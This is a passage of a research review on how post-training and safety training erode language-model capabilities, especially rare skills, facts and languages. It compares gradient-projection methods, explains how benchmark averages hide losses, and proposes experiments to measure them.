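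Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and resistance to false claims, but the error bars over six training runs were wide, so its lead over the other methods is uncertain. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about divisors only when the narrow data corrected mistakes about divisors, not when it corrected mistakes on more distant subjects. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that narrow data may mainly protect subjects close in meaning to its own, although they give no separate figures for gradient projection.

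In their other experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 samples of helpful and harmless answers to keep it well behaved elsewhere. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on those samples and from DPO. Using the samples as a constraint worked better than adding them to the training data, which slightly reduced alignment.

### What applies to safety training

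In OGPSA, GSM8K may have protected factual answers only by stopping the model from refusing harmless questions. That cannot explain why maths problems preserved some programming ability in the pruning experiments, because pruning does not teach a model to refuse. Shared input directions are a more likely cause, which makes it more plausible that one domain can protect part of another in safety training too. However, the shared part could be quite general, such as the ability to produce a long and orderly answer.

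The losses that narrow reference data causes in pruning are less likely to carry over to projection. A pruning method has a fixed number of weights to keep, so keeping more for maths leaves fewer for code. Projection has no such limit, so adding maths samples gives NSPO more directions to protect, and other abilities lose protection only if the extra samples push those abilities' directions below the eigenvalue threshold. A broad mixture is therefore better for other abilities than the pruning results suggest, but it may reduce safety more.

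Pruning also overstates the damage that a safety update would do to a domain missing from the reference data. Pruning changes weights throughout the model, so it is likely to damage any direction the reference data don't cover. A safety update moves the weights strongly in only a few directions, so it does little harm to an uncovered capability unless that capability depends on one of them. This may be why Niu and colleagues found almost no difference between code, maths and general text as reference data for NSPO. Xu and colleagues similarly found small differences when they removed only 30% of the weights. If this explanation is right, the choice of domains would matter more in longer or more aggressive safety training.

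The evidence transfers better to NSPO than to OGPSA because the compression methods, like NSPO, use layer inputs instead of loss gradients. Text that a model writes itself would be a natural source of inputs for NSPO but would be less suitable for OGPSA. The expected loss gradient on a model's own unfiltered samples is zero, so the average over a few hundred samples would be almost entirely noise.

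The mixture experiment could be repeated almost unchanged with NSPO. A researcher would train one model with reference data from all four domains and four more models that each leave out a different domain, then compare how well the models kept the ability whose domain was left out. The safety training would have to be strong enough to cause clear capability losses without projection, and the test should include a rare skill that none of the reference samples exercises.

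## Which capabilities post-training erodes, and whether rare ones go first

Post-training can make a model much worse at working in other languages while barely changing its exam scores. Rare facts and skills may be more fragile than common ones, but no study has isolated frequency as a cause of forgetting. Many apparent losses are changes in how a model answers. With gradient projection, a few reference samples may prevent such changes without protecting the underlying skills. This may have happened when OGPSA used only maths problems as reference data.

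### Counting the answers that change

A benchmark score can understate forgetting because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%. But the model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting and backward transfer separately. Forgetting is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Backward transfer is the share that it answers wrongly before the stage and correctly after it.

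Most of their questions are multiple-choice, so some changes come from lucky guesses. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If a is the accuracy, the share of lucky guesses is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1), and the forgetting expected from chance alone is

(1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

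Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, with 14% of answers going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2% in each direction. Subtracting this leaves 12% forgetting and 2% backward transfer, whereas the scores alone show only a 10-point loss.

The correction doesn't account for questions a model gets right only some of the time. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so a model that gets a question right 80% of the time will go from right to wrong in 16% of pairs of runs, even without any training. In practice this noise seems small, at least for large models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning apparently changed very little, showed only 0.7% forgetting in one of the most fragile categories and 2.5% in another.

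### Where the losses concentrate

Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 combinations of model and training. The training stages were further pretraining on code or maths, instruction tuning, and training on written-out reasoning that started from either a base or an instruction-tuned model. The table shows the effect of instruction tuning on two models, as corrected percentages of all questions.

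| Category | Qwen2.5-7B, forgotten | Qwen2.5-7B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, forgotten | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 9.2 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
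| Maths | 4.2 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| All | 8.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Culture and knowledge lost the most, but the labels are misleading, so this doesn't necessarily mean that obscure facts were lost. "Culture" has only two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories. Law, history and geography, which depend heavily on facts, are in the liberal arts group, where forgetting was below average. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly because they showed similar trends, which makes the differences between categories look larger.

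Reasoning training produced a similar pattern. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, forgetting was 29.0% in culture and 3.3% in maths. In Qwen models, average forgetting from instruction tuning fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, but forgetting in culture rose from 11.7% to 15.2%. Instruction tuning often includes safety data, but the comparison does not separate the effect of safety data from that of the other data.

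### Competence, default behaviour and execution

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of abilities, in three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. "WILL" covers what it does by default, including whether it answers at all and how fully. "HOW" covers how reliably it follows instructions, for example by keeping to a format or remembering earlier turns of a conversation.

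They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. The table shows the average change from the original models after SFT on legal data.

| Ability | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills (CAN) | −4.3% | stable | −11.3% |
| Multilingual tests (CAN) | −29.4% | large loss | little change |
| Coverage of the expected points (WILL) | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
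| Length of answers (WILL) | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Instruction following (HOW) | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |

Model size did not consistently predict the losses, and model family mattered more. Qwen was the most stable family overall but lost much of its multilingual ability. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual results fell by 16.4%, but it gained slightly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on IFEval, so a developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have missed the loss.

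DPO did much less damage than SFT. With the same amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate, the average loss was 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with SFT. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses. For example, Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. This quick recovery suggests that SFT had changed how the model tends to respond more than what it can do.

Thede and colleagues used general chat, coding, reasoning and question answering for half of the legal SFT data, about 30,000 examples, to preserve broad abilities. These examples did not prevent the multilingual losses. If they were mostly in English, the losses reflect poor coverage of other languages in the replay data, and a large reference set drawn from the same sources could have the same gap.

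The multilingual tests range from German and French to Swahili and Telugu, but the published averages do not show whether the less common languages lost more. One of the tests has 50 questions in each of ten languages. With so few questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so even separate scores for each language would reveal only large differences.

### Whether frequency is the cause

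Rare facts may be more fragile than common ones. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes how, during pretraining, updates from dissimilar text overwrite rare facts, while repetition renews common ones. Safety training repeats neither kind of fact much, so any difference in fragility there would have to come from how firmly the model had learned each fact beforehand.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a common question a probability of 0.9 and the most likely wrong answer 0.05. The gap between their natural logarithms is 2.9. For a rare fact with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the gap is only 0.13. A safety update that shifts both gaps by 0.5 towards the wrong answer changes only the model's answer about the rare fact.

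The most direct test used identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 pairs of terms and identifiers and held back another 400. The model already knew 43 of the 800 pairs and got 24 of these wrong at least once during training. Known pairs in the training data went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of those held back (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.03 to 0.32).

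None of the three frequency measures was a statistically significant predictor of forgetting, but the estimated effect of how often an identifier appears in medical articles was large. When this frequency (on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation higher, the rate of forgetting was a third as high, with an interval for that ratio from 0.10 to 1.16. The study had only 24 losses and five predictors, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It gives much stronger evidence that including a fact in training protects it.

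*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on updated facts, and found that an entity's frequency best predicted whether they learned or kept the new information. The models briefly learned facts about common entities and then forgot them, and they hardly learned facts about rare entities at all. Because these facts were new, the result does not show which existing facts a model would lose first. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from earlier work that alignment can suppress rare details in favour of a generic style of answer. This could happen even if the model still stores the details.

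Languages provide more evidence, but several possible causes of forgetting vary together. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), instruction-following models lost the most translation quality on language pairs where neither language was in the fine-tuning data. These pairs often excluded English, and the models were usually weaker at them from the start. The greater loss could therefore come from rarity in pretraining, initial weakness or absence from the fine-tuning data. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong language, which does not necessarily mean that the model had forgotten the right one.

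Post-training can also weaken a model in languages that the training data include. *CroCo* (2026) reports that SFT on translated data lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points in six of seven languages, and by only 0.1 points in the seventh, English. This fits the idea that common languages are safer, but English was probably also the only language whose training data were not translations. Preference tuning on pairs of the models' own answers never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points in any language, so the training method and data quality can matter more than how common a language is.

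### Object detectors outside their vocabulary

Image models show a similar blind spot in testing. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four object detectors on collections of 247 images, 185 of them for training. They then tested the detectors on 21,861 objects from classes that all four had learned in pretraining but that the new task did not name.

The main measure, coverage, is the share of objects for which at least one of a detector's 300 best candidate boxes overlaps the true box by a required amount. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the detector OWLv2, coverage fell from 97.96% to 78.00% at a required overlap of 0.5, and from 90.06% to 37.82% at 0.7. Average precision, which also requires the right name, fell from 55.64 to 7.17, which suggests that the model could rarely name objects correctly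 even though it could still find most of them at the 0.5 overlap.

All four detectors improved on their new task but lost coverage of other objects. Across five training runs of one detector, differing only in random seed, the run that scored best on the new task had the worst coverage of other objects. A good score on the new task therefore did not guarantee that the detector had kept its older abilities.

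Leaving a class out of the new task explains only part of the lost coverage. OWLv2's coverage of objects that the task did name also fell by 42 points, from 91.19% to 48.99% at the stricter threshold, compared with 52 points for the omitted classes. The narrow range of training images may have caused much of both losses.

Bui and colleagues did not choose the omitted classes for their rarity. In a separate test on 752 categories, coverage fell by between 2.75 and 9.31 points for categories the detectors had learned in pretraining and rose for categories they had never learned. A similar floor effect could hide forgetting in language models. The rarest facts may appear stable simply because the model never learned them, so any comparison has to start from facts it did learn.

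### Losses that came from the answer format

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Commonsense scores fell in all 12 trained versions, by 3.0 points overall. When the same questions restricted the possible answers, scores instead rose by 1.7 points after training. The models had kept the ability but did not show it in long, free-form answers.

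Much of the apparent damage came from answers that lacked the final line the scoring program searched for. An early version of the fine-tuned OpenAI model left out this line in 70% of its answers. It scored 74.6% in maths, compared with 90.7% for the original model, but 92.2% on the answers that included the line. Those answers may have been to easier questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model lost no skill. For the Alibaba model, reinforcement learning later cut the share of answers without the line from 24% to 2.5%.

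Scores also varied widely between training runs. The same recipe with three random seeds gave average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Three runs are too few to measure this variation well, but a spread of 7.7 points is enough to make a single comparison before and after training unreliable.

Even after a repair to its answer format, the OpenAI model was still 3.2 points worse on general tests in Greek. Those tests compare the probabilities of possible answers without requiring a written reply, so a missing final line cannot explain the difference. The training data were mostly Greek, with some English, so the study is better evidence about how to measure forgetting than about what happens to languages that training leaves out.

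Harmon and colleagues had the same problem. Models trained on code seemed to forget a great deal when asked questions without examples, partly because they put their answers inside programs. They seemed to forget much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

### Telling a lost ability from an unexpressed one

A model can stop showing an ability long before it loses it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 training steps. For some time afterwards, it could still use a French passage to predict an English continuation, and it recovered its French immediately when French text returned to the training data. After roughly 100 steps, its internal representations of French began to degrade,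 and relearning French became much slower.

Suppression of a behaviour and loss of its underlying representation depend differently on the learning rate η. With the optimizer Adam, each step moves a parameter by about η, so t steps move it about ηt if they all go in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. In experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppress a behaviour was proportional to 1/η, as expected from steps in a constant direction. The time to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η², which fits random drift. Tripling the learning rate would therefore make suppression three times faster and loss of the representation nine times faster.

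A constant push against many abilities at once can show up in a few reference gradients, and OGPSA can then remove it. Random drift spreads over a huge number of directions, so removing two of them has almost no effect. NSPO blocks drift along the input directions it protects, but not along directions that only an unseen capability uses. A penalty that pulled the parameters back towards their original values, which needs no reference data, slowed or prevented the deeper loss.

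A model can also recover forgotten facts without further training on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a language model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. If the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts recovered as training continued and eroded only later, but if they were about real entities, it never recovered. A test early in training can therefore show a loss that is only temporary.

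To test whether an ability survives, a researcher can first change how the model has to answer, by fixing the format, putting examples in the prompt or comparing answer probabilities. If the score recovers, the training mainly changed how the model expresses the ability. Sampling many answers can reveal weaker traces of it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi drew 50 answers to each question and counted a fact as present if at least one was correct. This works for long identifiers, which a model is very unlikely to guess, but not for questions with four options, where 50 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

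If the ability still does not appear, the researcher can check whether the model uses it to understand a prompt, as in the French test, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the relevant information from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model can use it. A more practical check is to retrain the model on a few examples. If it relearns the skill much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, most of the skill was still there.

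### Why averages miss rare losses

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and that a rare skill accounts for 1% of them, or ten questions. If safety training destroys the skill completely, the score falls by at most one point. If the model previously got seven of the ten right, it falls by 0.7 points. The standard error of a score of 70% is

√(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

and for the difference between two independent scores it is about 2 points. The total loss of the skill is therefore well within the noise. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.7 points, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 67,000 questions for each model.

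Comparing answers to the same questions before and after training reduces the noise, but only if few other answers change. If the seven lost answers were the only changes, the probability of all seven going in the same direction by chance would be 1.6%. But instruction tuning typically changes many more. With 8% of answers going from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, 190 answers change. The standard deviation of gains minus losses from chance alone is about √190 ≈ 14 answers, twice the number lost with the rare skill.

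### A test that would detect them

Testing for rare losses requires a separate set of questions for each skill. If a model scores 70% on 200 questions about one skill, losing that skill completely would lower the score to zero, but smaller losses can be detected too. For example, if 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the score falls to 60%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent would ignore which answers changed, and the drop would be only just significant at the usual 5% level.

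Testing many skills increases the risk of false alarms. With 50 skills, a simple correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%, and the result with 200 questions per skill is no longer significant. With 300 questions per skill and the same rates of change, 45 answers get worse and 15 get better, which is significant. The full test would have 15,000 questions, fewer than a quarter of the 67,000 that a general benchmark would need to detect the loss of one skill.

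To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers could use a model such as OLMo, whose training text is public, and count how often each fact appears. They could then compare questions of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of well-known and obscure people. They would need to pair each rare fact with a common one that the model answers with similar confidence before safety training, and keep both facts out of the safety and reference data. Repeating the comparison without matching for confidence would show how much extra damage rare facts suffer because the model is less confident about them.

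The way researchers choose test questions can make a model seem to forget more than it did. If they keep only the questions that the model answered correctly once, they include some lucky guesses, and more of these will be about rare facts. The model would often get those questions wrong on a second attempt even without training. Researchers should therefore use one set of runs to select the questions and a fresh set to measure the score before training.

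The next step is to train the model with and without projection, to the same level of safety and with several random seeds. Each version answers every question freely and in a fixed format, so that the researchers can separate lost knowledge from changes in how the model expresses it. Suppose ordinary safety training lowers scores by 10 points on common facts and 20 on rare ones, while training with projection lowers them by 4 and 18. Projection would then have prevented 60% of the loss on common facts but only 10% on rare ones. Repeating the comparison with larger reference sets and more domains would directly measure how much reference data it takes to protect rare skills.
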